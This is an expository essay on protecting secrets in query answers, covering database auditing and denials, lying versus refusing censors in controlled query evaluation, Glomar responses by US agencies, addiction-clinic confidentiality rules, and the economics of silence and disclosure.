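The proof that denials reveal nothing holds whatever the questioner believes about the data, because the probability of a denial is the same for every data set. The safety of the answers depends much more on what the questioner knows. Someone who already knows the values of 719 people in a group of 720 can subtract them from the sum to get the last one. The sum auditor doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that the questioner starts out knowing only the public distribution. It also assumes that the entries are independent. If relatives in the database tend to have similar values, an answer about one can reveal more about another than the auditor calculates.

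Mardziel and colleagues note the same caveat about their own method, which assumes that the website's initial belief about the user was accurate. They suggest protecting the user against a whole family of initial beliefs. For example, the system might assume only that ages span 30 to 60 and that no age is more than twice as likely as another. Tracking how even one initial belief changes takes a lot of computation. In one of their examples, the system divides the possible birthdays and birth years into regions, and one question about whether the user's age is a round number increases the number of regions from 3 to 18. Mardziel and colleagues cap the number of regions and replace exact probabilities with upper and lower bounds. The system may then reject some safe queries, but it never approves one that breaks the limit.

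The distribution must also be public, meaning that the auditor doesn't derive it from the private data. If an auditor estimated the spread of salaries from the database, its decisions would depend on the data. Its denials would leak information again, perhaps by showing that somebody in the database earns an unusually large amount.

If several people ask questions and the auditor keeps a separate history for each, two of them can combine answers that were safe separately and may learn a private value. The auditor can prevent this by keeping one history for everyone, but then a questioner who doesn't see the whole history can't predict every denial. A denial might therefore reveal something about what other people asked and were told. It wouldn't expose anyone's private value, because the shared history is safe even for someone who sees all of it.

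The program must meet the definition in its behaviour as well as its output. If it computed the true answer first and took longer for some values than others, the delay before a denial would depend on the data. A leak through a system's behaviour is called a side channel. The proof covers only the decision to deny or answer, so the programmer has to rule out these timing differences separately.

Finally, the probabilistic guarantee holds on average for data from the assumed distribution, but does not protect every possible data set. If all 720 people in a group happen to have values very close to 1, the auditor still releases their sum, because it decides without checking the values. The sum is nearly 720, so the questioner learns everybody's value almost exactly.

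## What does protection against leaking denials cost?

An auditor whose denials reveal nothing must turn down some queries that it could have answered safely. How many it turns down depends on what information it uses to decide. The most cautious auditors use only the query sets, which are the groups of people the queries cover. Others also use the past answers, as the simulatable auditor for maximums does. The most permissive also use the true answer to the new query.

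Given the same history, an auditor that uses more information can answer more queries. If it uses only the query sets, it must refuse unless the answers would be safe for every possible data set. If it also uses the past answers, it can ignore the data sets that they rule out. If it uses the true answer to the new query, it needs to check only the real data, but its decision to answer or refuse can then leak information about that data.

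### Limits on group size and overlap

*Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) showed that a database can protect individual values by restricting the queries, without examining any answers. Each query must ask for the sum over exactly k people, and no two queries may share more than r people. The attacker may already know l of the values, where l is less than k − 1. A monitor enforces these rules, counts the queries, and stops answering before there are enough for an attack.

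An attacker has to plan queries that fit these rules. Suppose k is 3, r is 1, and the attacker wants the salary of person 7. The attacker arranges six other people in two rows of three and asks for the sum of each row, then for the sum of each of the three columns with person 7 added. Together, the column sums include each of the six people once and person 7 three times. Subtracting the two row sums leaves three times person 7's salary. The attack takes five queries, so the monitor must stop answering after four.

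In general, an attacker needs at least (2k − (l + 1))/r queries. To expose an entry, the attacker adds some answers and subtracts others, possibly after scaling them, until everything cancels except the target and up to l values already known. Each subtracted query shares at most r people with any added query, so cancelling all k people in an added query would take at least k/r subtracted queries. Likewise, cancelling everyone in a subtracted query would take at least k/r added queries. The total would then be at least 2k/r, but the l + 1 entries that don't have to cancel reduce this by at most (l + 1)/r.

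Dobkin and colleagues proved a smaller limit, 1 + (k − (l + 1))/r, by counting only the queries needed for every unwanted entry to appear at least twice. Later papers on auditing use the larger limit, (2k − (l + 1))/r. The four general attacks that Dobkin and colleagues constructed take exactly that many queries, so no higher limit is possible in those cases.

For groups of 100 people, the formula allows the monitor to answer this many queries:

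| Largest permitted overlap | Attacker knows no values | Attacker knows 50 values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 198 | 148 |
| 10 people | 19 | 14 |
| 50 people | 3 | 2 |

The monitor then denies every new query forever, even if nobody has attempted an attack. A strict overlap limit raises the number of queries allowed before this happens, but leaves few groups to ask about. In a database of 1,000 people, a questioner can form at most ten groups of 100 if no two groups can share more than one person. Eleven such groups would need at least 1,045 people, because their sizes add up to 1,100 and each of their 55 pairs can share at most one person.

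The limit also applies only to sums. Dobkin and colleagues showed that an attacker who asks for medians of k people can find someone's value with at most 3(k + 1)/2 + 2 queries, or 11 for groups of five, if the groups can overlap freely.

### Checking who is in each group

The monitor denies so much because it uses little of the information in the query sets. The linear algebra test for sums, described earlier, also works without the answers, but it checks exactly who is in each group. An example from *Secure Databases* shows how much this helps. Nine contributors have given money to political parties, and the database reveals twelve totals, one for each industry, political leaning, level of favouritism shown by the administration, and region. Each total covers three contributors, and together the totals reveal every contribution, including the first contributor's $60,000.

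The sugar industry and the Northeast have two contributors in common. If the monitor permits an overlap of two, it can answer only two of the twelve queries. If it permits an overlap of one, it can answer four. The linear algebra test allows ten when the questioner asks for the totals in the order above and starts the regions with the Northeast. After those ten answers, one could still raise six of the contributions by the same amount and lower the other three by twice that amount each without changing any of those totals. Answering either of the remaining queries, for the West or the South, would rule out such changes and reveal every contribution, so the auditor denies both.

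The questioner can still work out from those ten answers that the first contributor gave between $36,000 and $63,000, because contributions can't be negative. The test permits this because it treats the entries as unrestricted numbers and prevents only exact disclosure.

The extra answers also require more storage and computation. An auditor for n people may need to store n equations with n coefficients each, which is 100 million numbers for 10,000 people. *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* notes that Audit Expert, a method Chin and Ozsoyoglu proposed in 1982, was thought suitable only for small databases when it checked queries as they arrived. Audit Expert needs much less time and storage in a static mode, where the owner decides in advance which queries the database will answer, so it can then handle large databases too.

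### How often does a large database deny a sum?

*Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (Nabar, Marthi and colleagues, 2006) found that an auditor for sums denies few queries when the database is large. Size helps because it raises the limit on how many independent sums the auditor can release. For n people the limit is at most n − 1, because n independent equations would determine every entry, so a database of 10,000 people allows at most 9,999. Once the auditor reaches the limit, it can answer only queries whose answers follow from earlier ones.

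Compromises are also unlikely at first if the groups are unrelated. Suppose a questioner forms two groups from 20 people, tossing a coin for each person to decide who is in the first group and tossing again for the second. The chance that the groups differ by exactly one person, which would expose that person, is about 1 in 52,000. The chance falls rapidly with more people.

Real questions are often related, though. If an analyst asks for a department's total salary and then for the total excluding its head, the auditor will deny the second query, however large the database is. If the auditor keeps one history for everyone, a hostile user can also ask for so many independent sums that the auditor then denies almost everything others ask. The owner can keep important statistics available by entering those queries into the history first. So the finding by Nabar and colleagues is encouraging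 for ordinary use of a large database, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular user will get an answer.

### What past answers add

Past answers don't affect the test for sums of unrestricted numbers, but they help with maximums. In the earlier example with five entries, the simulatable auditor gave the larger of entries 3 and 4 if the first two answers were equal, and denied the query if they were 10 and 8. An auditor that uses only the query sets must deny in both cases, because the query sets are the same.

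The table compares this query with the one used in the attack on salaries, where the questioner knows the highest of four salaries and asks for the highest among three of them.

| What the auditor looks at | Larger of entries 3 and 4, after two equal answers | Highest of three salaries, after the highest of four | Do denials leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query sets | Denied | Denied | No |
| Query sets and past answers | Answered | Denied | No |
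| Query sets, past answers and the true answer | Answered | Answered unless the missing person earns the most | Yes |

Nabar and colleagues also built auditors for maximum queries, and for maximum and minimum queries together. Mixing the two can expose an entry in new ways. Suppose the larger of entries 1 and 2 is 5, and the smaller of entries 1 and 3 is also 5. The first answer means entry 1 is at most 5, and the second means it is at least 5, so it must be 5. An auditor that checked maximums and minimums separately would miss this because each answer is safe alone.

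Their auditors cover partial disclosure as well as exact disclosure, and for partial disclosure they use probabilistic inference. A small case shows what such an auditor has to calculate. Suppose three entries are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. The larger of entries 1 and 2 is 9, and the smaller of entries 1 and 3 is 4. There are three possibilities:

- Entry 1 is 9 and entry 3 is 4. Entry 2 must then be below 9, which has a probability of 0.9.
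- Entry 2 is 9 and entry 1 is 4. Entry 3 must then be above 4, which has a probability of 0.6.
- Entry 2 is 9 and entry 3 is 4. Entry 1 must then be between 4 and 9, which has a probability of 0.5.

Dividing each number by their total of 2 gives probabilities of 45, 30 and 25 percent. The answers don't determine entry 1, but there is a 75 percent chance that it is exactly 4 or exactly 9. When many queries overlap, the number of possibilities to weigh can grow very quickly.

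### Counting what each denial leaks

An auditor can also use the true answer when deciding whether to deny a query, and keep track of what its denials reveal. According to Shmatikov's slides, it is unclear how to include past denials in later decisions. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* does this with parametric optimisation, which solves a problem for a range of values of an unknown quantity, such as the answer the auditor withheld.

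In Nissim's interval example, the withheld answer is the sum of two entries between 0 and 100, and an entry is compromised if it can be narrowed to a range one unit wide. For every possible sum, the auditor finds the lowest and highest value each entry could have. These ranges show that a denial reveals a sum of at most 1 or at least 199, and the auditor adds this fact to the history.

The gain in usefulness can be large. If the entries are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, this auditor denies the sum of the first two entries only once in 10,000 cases. A simulatable auditor that checks every consistent data set always denies it, because the sum might be 0. The cost comes after a denial. If the questioner then asks for the sum of the second and third entries, the auditor can answer only if that sum is between 99 and 101, which happens about once in 75 cases.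 Any other sum would show whether the first two entries are near 0 or near 100.

An auditor that remembers its denials can still expose someone by denying a query. To prevent that, it must also deny some queries that would have been safe to answer. In the earlier example of three non-negative whole numbers that add up to 15, the auditor could deny the query for the largest number whenever that number is 5, 6 or 7, and answer otherwise. It would then answer in 108 of the 136 possible cases. A denial would leave 28 cases, in which each number could be anything from 1 to 7. The simulatable auditor would deny the query in all 136 cases.

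This compromise is less robust than a simulatable denial, because its safety depends on what else the questioner knows. Someone who knows that all three numbers are multiples of 5 can infer from the denial that each is 5, but would learn nothing from a simulatable denial.

Accounting for denials also takes a lot of computation. To check one possible answer, an auditor that protects ranges may have to find the lowest and highest possible value of every entry, which means solving 2,000 optimisation problems for 1,000 people. *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes auditing ranges as taking excessive time and storage when users can ask for arbitrary statistics. Denials add to the work because they can split the possible data sets into separate pieces, as in the interval example. Ten denials that each split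 the possibilities in two could leave 1,024 pieces to check.

### From denials to noise

Researchers largely turned to adding random noise to answers, because a system that gives an approximate answer to every query issues no denials that could leak information. The leading standard is differential privacy, which requires that adding or removing any one person's record change the probability of any output by no more than a small fixed factor. Noisy answers also work better than exact ones for long series of queries. *A Multiplicative Weights Mechanism for Privacy Preserving Data Analysis* presents a differentially private method for answering large numbers of counting queries, even when the questioner chooses each one after seeing the earlier answers. Its error grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries.

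## Is lying safer than refusing?

A database can also protect a secret by lying. Researchers have compared lying with refusing in databases made up of logical statements, such as "this applicant has cancer". In controlled query evaluation, a user asks whether a statement is true, and a component called the censor checks whether the true answer would reveal a secret. If it would, the censor refuses to answer or gives a false answer.

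The censor uses a policy that lists the statements to protect and a log of everything the questioner presumably knows, including background knowledge and the answers so far. An answer is harmful if adding it to the log would make the log logically imply a protected statement.

### When to refuse a yes-or-no question

In *Answering Queries Without Revealing Secrets* (1983), George Sicherman, Wiebren de Jonge and Reind van de Riet studied how refusing to answer can reveal a secret, two decades before the work on simulatable auditing. They set out several criteria for when to refuse and showed which are safe if the questioner knows nothing about what is secret. They also proved that one criterion is safe even if the questioner knows which information is secret.

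Suppose an employer can query a database about job applicants, and the policy protects the statement that an applicant has cancer. Biskup and Weibert, in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, call this a potential secret because it is sensitive only if it is true. The database may reveal that an applicant does not have cancer.

Refusing only when the true answer is secret reveals the diagnosis, because the employer gets a "no" for every healthy applicant and a refusal for every applicant with cancer. The safe rule is to refuse if either possible answer would be harmful. Since "yes" would be harmful, the censor refuses for every applicant. The employer could have predicted these refusals from the policy and the log, as with simulatable auditing. But healthy applicants can no longer use the database to show that they don't have cancer.

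Studer (2020), in *No-Go Theorems for Data Privacy*, proved that a censor that never lies can't avoid this kind of cost. The theorem concerns three desirable properties:

- An effective censor never gives answers that imply a secret.
- A minimally invasive censor withholds or changes an answer only if the true answer would lead to a secret.
- A repudiating censor always leaves room for denial, because some database without any secrets would have produced the same responses.

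A truthful censor can have at most two of these properties if its answers don't depend on future queries. The proof uses the same situation as the cancer question, where the secret is true and the questioner asks about it directly. An effective and truthful censor must then refuse. For the refusal to be deniable, the censor would also have to refuse for some database in which the secret is false. But the true answer would be harmless there, so a minimally invasive censor would give it.

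Many databases are incomplete, so "I don't know" is a third possible answer. A refusal can then show that the database contains the information. Studer compares this to a father who asks his daughter who broke a toy. She doesn't want to betray her brother or lie, so she refuses to answer. Her father realises that she knows who did it, because otherwise she could have said she didn't know.

Biskup and Weibert designed a censor for incomplete databases. If only "yes" would be harmful, it refuses when the true answer is "yes" or "I don't know", and it still answers "no" truthfully, so healthy applicants can get a clear answer again. Their decision table has twelve cases. The censor refuses in the four where the true answer would be harmful and in three others, and they showed that a safe censor needs at least three such extra refusals.

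This censor meets their definition of confidentiality, because the employer can never be certain that the database records cancer. But it doesn't meet the condition under which refusals reveal nothing, because refusals are more likely for some records than for others. Suppose the database records cancer for 10 of 1,000 applicants, no cancer for 900, and nothing either way for 90. A refusal raises the chance that an applicant has a recorded cancer from 1 percent to 10 percent. Applicants with missing records also come under suspicion.

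### Why lies have to fit together

A lying censor would tell the employer that no applicant has cancer. This looks better than refusing because the employer sees nothing unusual, but lying becomes difficult when the policy protects several logically connected statements.

Biskup and Weibert describe a database that covers AIDS, cancer and influenza, with a policy that protects the first two. The employer knows that anyone the database lists as ill has at least one of the three. Suppose an applicant has only cancer. The employer asks whether the applicant is ill and whether the applicant has influenza. The true answers are "yes" and "no". Neither alone reveals a protected disease, but together they imply that the applicant has AIDS or cancer.

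If the employer now asks about AIDS, a "yes" would imply AIDS and a "no" would imply cancer. Either way, the employer would believe a protected statement. If the censor ignored the log and said "no" to both diseases, the answers would contradict what the employer already knows, and the employer would realise that the censor had lied. Biskup and Weibert (2005), in *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases*, call it a "hopeless situation" for lying when every possible answer is harmful.

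To avoid this, a lying censor must also protect the disjunction of the secrets, here "AIDS or cancer". It therefore has to start lying when asked about influenza, even though influenza isn't secret. The table compares this censor with a refusing censor that protects only the two diseases separately.

| Question | True answer | Refusing censor | Lying censor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the applicant ill? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
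| Influenza? | No | No | Yes (a lie) |
| AIDS? | No | Refused | No |
| Cancer? | Yes | Refused | No (a lie) |

The lying censor's answers consistently describe someone with influenza. The refusing censor gives a true answer about influenza, but the employer can work out that the applicant has AIDS or cancer. This satisfies the policy because the employer can't be certain of either disease, but the employer might reject the applicant anyway. To prevent that, the owner would have to add the disjunction "AIDS or cancer" to the refusing censor's policy as well.

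Studer's second, more general theorem states that a censor that never refuses can't be both effective and minimally invasive, again provided that its answers don't depend on future queries. Suppose a database records that a patient has diseases A and B, both secret, but not whether the patient smokes. Someone asks, "If the patient smokes, does the patient have A?" and "If the patient doesn't smoke, does the patient have B?" Both true answers are "yes", and neither reveals which disease the patient has.

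The questioner then asks whether the patient smokes. If the censor says "yes", the questioner can infer A from the first answer. If it says "unknown", the questioner can infer B from the second. The questioner knows that the database contains only simple facts, so the second answer can be true only if the database records smoking or B, and "unknown" rules out smoking. The censor should have lied to the second question, even though the true answer still seemed harmless then.

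Protecting the disjunction isn't always possible. Studer gives the example of a hospital that wants to hide each patient's diagnosis. The disjunction of all the diagnoses is that the patient has some disease, and everyone already assumes that about hospital patients.

### Which method gives more information?

How lying compares with refusing depends on whether the questioner knows the policy. Biskup (2000), in *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying*, studied questioners who don't. A secrecy is a pair of opposite statements, such as "has cancer" and "does not have cancer", and the censor must hide which is true. Biskup found that refusing can protect the same secrets as lying while giving more useful answers.

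A refusal reveals less if the questioner doesn't know what the censor is protecting. Suppose an employer knows that everyone who takes a certain drug has cancer, and asks whether an applicant takes it. A "yes" would reveal the diagnosis, but a "no" would not. If the employer knows that the censor is protecting the diagnosis, the censor must refuse whatever the answer is. If the employer doesn't know this, the censor may need to refuse only when the answer is "yes". A lying censor would say "no" in that case, and would have to keep its later answers consistent with that lie. The advantage of refusing is easily lost, however, because an employer who suspects that the censor is protecting a cancer diagnosis will treat the refusal as evidence.

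A year later, Biskup and Piero Bonatti studied questioners who know the policy. In *Lying versus refusal for known potential secrets* (2001), they considered secrets that are sensitive only if true and found that, under natural assumptions, lying and refusing can convey exactly the same information.

The comparison is easiest to see when both censors protect D, the disjunction of all the secrets. If a "yes" to some query would make D follow from the log, the lying censor says "no" and the refusing censor refuses, whatever the truth is. The "no" is safe because if both answers implied D, D would already follow from the log. A questioner who knows the rule could have predicted either censor's response, and so learns nothing from it. The same reasoning applies if "no" is the harmful answer. If neither answer is harmful, both censors tell the truth.

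The lies also don't make the two censors diverge on later questions. Each predictable answer would have to be true if D were false, so adding it to the log can't turn a harmless answer into one that implies D. In the example with three diseases, D is "AIDS or cancer". The lying censor would report influenza and deny AIDS and cancer for every applicant it had confirmed to be ill, while a refusing censor protecting D would refuse all three questions. With either censor, an employer who knows the rule learns only that the applicant is ill.

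Lying fails altogether when the questioner knows that the policy protects both a statement and its opposite. The disjunction of the two is a tautology, meaning it is true by logic alone, so no censor can hide it. If the employer asks directly whether an applicant has cancer, either answer would make the employer believe one of the two protected statements, so the censor has to refuse.

In *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation* (2002), Biskup and Bonatti brought these variations into one framework and added methods that combine lying and refusing. A combined censor lies if it safely can, and refuses only if every possible answer would be harmful. The refusal reveals nothing about the true answer because the censor would have refused whatever the true answer was.

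The combined censor can be more cooperative than either method alone. For the applicant with cancer, it would truthfully say that the applicant is ill and doesn't have influenza, then refuse the questions about AIDS and cancer. It doesn't have to protect the disjunction, because it can still refuse when no safe lie is left. It also avoids the extra refusals that a purely refusing censor needs. For example, if the employer's first question is about cancer, the combined censor says "no" for every applicant.

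### Comparing answers with those from a database without secrets

A censor can keep every secret out of its answers and still reveal one through its choice of what to hide. In *A False Sense of Security* (2022, summarised in 2023), Bonatti argues that several published methods have this weakness. They check only that no secret follows logically from the visible statements and answers. This check is adequate only if attackers don't know the protection method, or at least don't know the general rules in the database. The papers proposing these methods don't state these assumptions, which Bonatti considers typically false in practice.

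*CQE in Description Logics Through Instance Indistinguishability* (Cima, Lembo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that passes the simple test. A company wants to hide that one of its suppliers works on both Project A and Project B. If a supplier works on both, the censor removes every answer that names that supplier as working on Project A, but still confirms that someone works on Project A.

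Suppose the company has only one supplier, which works on both projects. The censor confirms that this supplier works on Project B and that some supplier works on Project A, but doesn't name the one on Project A. By themselves, these answers allow for a different supplier on Project A, but the censor would have named a supplier that worked only on Project A. A questioner who knows this rule can therefore conclude that the unnamed supplier works on both projects.

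The stronger test, indistinguishability, requires that for every database containing secrets, there is one without secrets for which the system gives exactly the same answers. In the example, a safe censor would answer every query as if the database had never recorded that the supplier works on Project A. It would therefore deny that anyone works on Project A. A questioner would see the same answers if the supplier worked only on Project B, so knowing the censor's rule wouldn't help them uncover the secret.

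Bonatti reports that many of the weaker methods are reversible. Different databases usually produce different censored versions, so an attacker who knows the method can work out the original from the censored version. Indistinguishability prevents this because at least one database without secrets has the same censored version.

Definitions of indistinguishability also vary in strength. Biskup and Weibert require an alternative database for each secret separately, while Studer requires a single alternative that contains none of the secrets. The refusing censor in the table of diseases meets both requirements. A database that listed the applicant as ill and free of influenza, but didn't record which protected disease they had, would produce the same responses. If the database had to record a yes or no for every disease, the censor would meet only the weaker requirement. An applicant with only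 AIDS and an applicant with only cancer would still produce the same responses, but every alternative would contain one of the two secrets.

The alternative database must also be believable. *A Confidentiality Model for Ontologies*, by Bonatti and Sauro, describes attacks that use background knowledge and introduces a stronger model that can detect them. Bonatti warns that some later methods, including Cima and colleagues' method, adopted a simplified version of this model that leaves out what attackers know about the structure of the database. For example, if a questioner knew that every project in the company's database had at least one supplier, the denial that anyone works on Project A would expose the censorship.

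### Telling the truth for as long as possible

A censor often has to choose between several safe ways to hide a secret. Suppose a policy protects the fact that some minor has a criminal record, and the database shows that Bob is a minor with a record. The censor can reveal that Bob is a minor or that he has a record, but not both. One way to avoid an arbitrary choice is to confirm a statement only if it holds under every optimal choice, meaning one that hides the secret while revealing as much as possible.

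*Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies* (Bonatti, Cima and colleagues, 2025) shows that this cautious method can reveal the secret. Suppose a questioner asks whether Bob is a minor or has a record. The system answers "yes", because the statement holds whichever fact the censor hides. The questioner then asks about each fact separately and gets "no" both times, because each fact is hidden under one of the two choices. If only one of the facts were true, the system would have had no reason to hide it, so the questioner can conclude that Bob is a minor with a record.

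The weakness comes from questions that use "or". Cima, Lembo and colleagues proved in *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) that a similar method is safe for yes-or-no questions that combine conditions only with "and", but not for those that use "or". A more restrictive version, which answers only from what all the optimal choices have in common, is safe for both. They also made it possible to hide which patients are in a hospital without denying that it has patients.

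Bonatti and colleagues proposed a different solution, which they call the "longest honeymoon" approach. The system answers truthfully for as long as it safely can, and the order of the questions determines what it hides. If the system is first asked whether Bob is a minor, it says "yes" and then denies that he has a record. If it is first asked about the record, it confirms the record and then denies that he is a minor. Either way, a database containing only the confirmed fact would have produced the same answers.

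This method gives every answer that the cautious one does, and sometimes more. Choosing in advance what to hide can't match it. If the owner had decided to hide Bob's age, for example, the system would have to deny that Bob is a minor even if that were the first question.

As in auditing, the system must keep one history for all users so that they can't combine their answers. One person's questions can therefore determine which false answers others receive. The history can also grow quickly, although Bonatti and colleagues expect that the system could discard many old queries.

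Bonatti and colleagues also studied how hard it is to compute the answers when the database uses a simple language for its general rules. Yes-or-no questions are manageable, because the system can rewrite them as ordinary database queries. Questions that ask for a list, such as the names of all minors, are intractable in general, though some restricted versions are feasible. They had not yet implemented the method but planned to test it.

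### The loss of trust in true answers

Studer's analysis of lying assumes that the questioner believes every answer. Studer argues that without this assumption, querying the database would be pointless because any answer might be a lie. The exception is a database that distorts individual records but keeps its statistics informative.

This assumption is hard to reconcile with a questioner who knows the censor's rule. If the employer knows that the censor denies cancer for every applicant, the employer learns nothing from a "no", even when it is true, so a healthy applicant gains no more from it than from a refusal. When both censors protect the disjunction, lying also protects no better against this employer than refusing.

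Lies mislead people who don't know the rule. Biskup and Weibert point out that a refusing database gives only reliable information, which matters in military applications and in hospitals, where doctors and nurses use it to choose the right medication. In the table of diseases, the lying censor would report to a doctor that the patient had influenza and not cancer, and the doctor might then treat the wrong disease. A refusal would at least show that the diagnosis was missing, and the doctor could look for it elsewhere.

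Lying can also make users doubt the true answers. Suppose a database gives 1,000 answers, including 10 lies, and its users discover one of the lies. They can't tell which other answers are false, so they would have to check all 999 to find the remaining nine.

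## When does official secrecy confirm what it hides?

Government officials face the censor's problem but can't lie freely, because courts and legislatures may punish them for it. When a truthful answer would reveal a secret, US agencies often say that they can "neither confirm nor deny" having the requested records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to try to salvage a sunken Soviet submarine. The reply protects a secret only if officials also give it when they have nothing to hide.

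### The Glomar case

In March 1975, several news organisations reported that the ship, publicly listed as a private research vessel, belonged to the US government. The government declined to comment. According to the blog Unredacted (2012), the *Los Angeles Times* then ran the headline "Administration Won't Talk About Sub Raised by CIA". Readers who expected the government to deny a false story could take its silence as evidence that this one was true.

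Other reports described the CIA's attempts to persuade editors not to publish. Harriet Ann Phillippi, a journalist, requested the agency's records of those attempts under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public obtain federal records unless an exemption applies. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny government involvement, and that whether such records existed was itself classified. Judge J. Skelly Wright (1976), in *Harriet Ann Phillippi, Appellant, v. Central Intelligence Agency*, compared this reply to withholding a document that says either "yes, we have records" or "no, we do not".

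Phillippi accepted that national security could sometimes justify such a reply, but objected that the CIA had defended it in secret. The lower court had ruled for the agency after reading two sealed affidavits. The appeals court reversed that decision and required the CIA to explain its position publicly in as much detail as possible, and to let Phillippi challenge the explanation, before a judge could consider secret evidence. The CIA lost this appeal, although Unredacted and the ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. CIA* both describe the case as a victory for the agency.

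By then the government had also filed documents in a Los Angeles tax case showing that it owned the ship and planned to operate it under commercial cover. Wright concluded that the government could no longer avoid officially confirming its involvement. The Carter administration then gave up the Glomar response. It acknowledged the CIA's role in May 1977, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Phillippi v. CIA*.

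Admitting that records exist does not oblige an agency to release them. The Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1981) reports that Phillippi lost the second appeal, so the CIA could withhold the documents about its efforts to suppress the story. Speculation about the ship continued after the admission. Bennett (2024) recounts that an appeals court in another 1981 case wondered whether it had been built for a "still-secret third function" besides salvage and mining.

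### Who else gets the same reply?

A Glomar response is a form of pooling. Suppose people ask an intelligence agency about 1,000 names, and the agency has files on 50 of them. If it gives the Glomar response for those 50 and says "no records" for the other 950, each Glomar response proves that a file exists. If it also gives the Glomar response for 200 of the 950, the chance that a name receiving it has a file is 50 in 250, or 20 percent. The chance stays at 5 percent only if the agency gives it for all 1,000 names.

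Pooling can't reduce suspicion that people already have, for instance from a newspaper story. The journalists and editors whom the CIA had contacted about the *Glomar Explorer* also knew about the contacts, so the reply couldn't hide the contacts from them.

A Glomar response suits questions about individuals better, because most people someone might ask about have no connection with intelligence work. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *D.C. appeals court upholds CIA Glomar response* describes a case in which an attorney asked the CIA and two other departments about a client's grandfather, Sveinn B. Valfells. The family didn't know why the United States had refused to let him in. The court upheld the CIA's response and rejected the argument that the agency had waived its right to give it.

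An agency can lose that right by officially acknowledging the fact it wants to hide. In 2013 the same court ruled that the CIA couldn't give a Glomar response to a request for records about drone strikes, because it had already acknowledged having such records. EPIC's notice *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013) contrasts this ruling with EPIC's own case against the National Security Agency (NSA). News organisations had widely reported a partnership between the NSA and Google, but the court found that the NSA itself had not acknowledged having the records EPIC requested.

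The exception needn't weaken the pooling, because whether an agency has acknowledged a fact is public information. The questioner can therefore predict the outcome, as with a simulatable auditor.

An agency can refuse to confirm something most newspaper readers believe. In the Phillippi case, the government argued that official confirmation has different consequences from rumour in international affairs. A foreign government can ignore a press report about an operation against it, but may feel forced to respond to an admission. In such cases the agency is trying to avoid making an official statement more than to keep the information secret, and a calculation of what the public has learned doesn't measure that interest. Wright left the CIA free to make this argument, but doubted that confirming its contacts with the press would reveal much more than the tax case already had.

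### How a clinic answers the telephone

US clinics that treat addiction must follow a similar rule, 42 CFR Part 2. An employer, relative or police officer may phone to ask whether someone is a patient. At a clinic that treats only addiction, a "yes" reveals the diagnosis.

The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Confidentiality of Alcohol and Drug Abuse Patient Records* (1975) treated denying that someone was a patient as just as much a disclosure as confirming it. Staff had to give a "noncommittal response" to every improper request. The department had considered suggesting that staff cite the regulation when they refused, but dropped the idea after public comments. Many hospitals keep some records that the regulation covers and some that it doesn't. If a hospital cited the regulation only when asked about covered records, the citation would reveal that the person had been treated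 for addiction.

A later version of the regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality restrictions* (2006), still barred clinics from revealing that someone was a patient. It let staff give callers a copy of the regulation as long as they didn't say that it applied to a particular person. But its last sentence also let them say that somebody "is not and never has been a patient", so patients and non-patients no longer had to get the same answer. If a clinic said this whenever it could, an employer could phone about a list of job applicants and identify the patients from the noncommittal answers, as with the database that refused to answer only for applicants with cancer.

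The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), now responsible for the rule, removed that sentence in 2017. In *Confidentiality of Substance Use Disorder Patient Records* (2017), SAMHSA agreed with a commenter that the change would hinder "fishing by third parties". Another commenter raised a problem with the rules for clinics that close, arguing that deleting the addiction entries from a person's records would draw attention to them.

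The current text, in the eCFR's *Confidentiality restrictions and safeguards*, no longer contains the permission to give negative answers, but it doesn't restore the explicit 1975 ban on them. Replies must not "affirmatively reveal" that someone has received treatment. A clinic could comply on every call and still reveal who its patients are by telling callers when someone isn't one, so the protection depends on staff giving the same answer every time.

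Under the rule, whether a facility may confirm that someone is there also depends on what it is known for treating. A general hospital may do so if this doesn't show that the person has a substance use disorder, since its patients have many different conditions. A clinic known only for treating addiction needs the patient's written consent or a court order, because confirming that someone is there would reveal why they are being treated.

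### Why silence counts as bad news

So far, the reply has had to be the same in both cases because someone might compare them. Economists have shown that silence can reveal information even when the listener has no earlier replies to compare it with. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), studied sellers who can prove the quality of their goods at no cost but are free to say nothing.

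Suppose a used car is equally likely to be worth $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 or $50,000, and the seller has a certificate showing its value. If buyers assume that a silent seller's car is of average quality, they will offer $30,000, so sellers with cars worth $40,000 or $50,000 will show their certificates. The remaining cars are worth $20,000 on average, so buyers lower their offer, and the seller of a $30,000 car also shows the certificate. That leaves an average of $15,000, and the seller of a $20,000 car does the same. Only the seller of the worst car stays silent, so buyers can infer its exact value from that silence. Economists call this unravelling.

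An official's "no comment" can confirm an accusation if people believe the official would deny a false one at once. Each denial of a false story strengthens that belief and makes the next "no comment" more damaging. Officials can prevent this by consistently refusing to comment, even when a denial would help.

Unravelling also stops if the silent party may have nothing to disclose, as Ronald Dye pointed out in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose that 50 of 100 car sellers have no certificate and cannot prove that they lack one, while the other 50 have certificates, 10 for each value. If the sellers of the $10,000 and $20,000 cars hide their certificates, the 70 silent sellers have cars worth about $25,700 on average. Buyers offer that much to anyone without a certificate, so the sellers of the $10,000 and $20,000 cars gain by hiding theirs, while the seller of a $30,000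 car still does better by showing it.

If only 10 of the 100 sellers have no certificate, the offer to silent sellers falls to about $17,100, and the only sellers who have a certificate and stay silent are those with the worst cars. The more often silence has an innocent cause, the less it reveals. If some press officers don't answer because nobody has briefed them, silence from one who knows the answer and can't share it reveals less.

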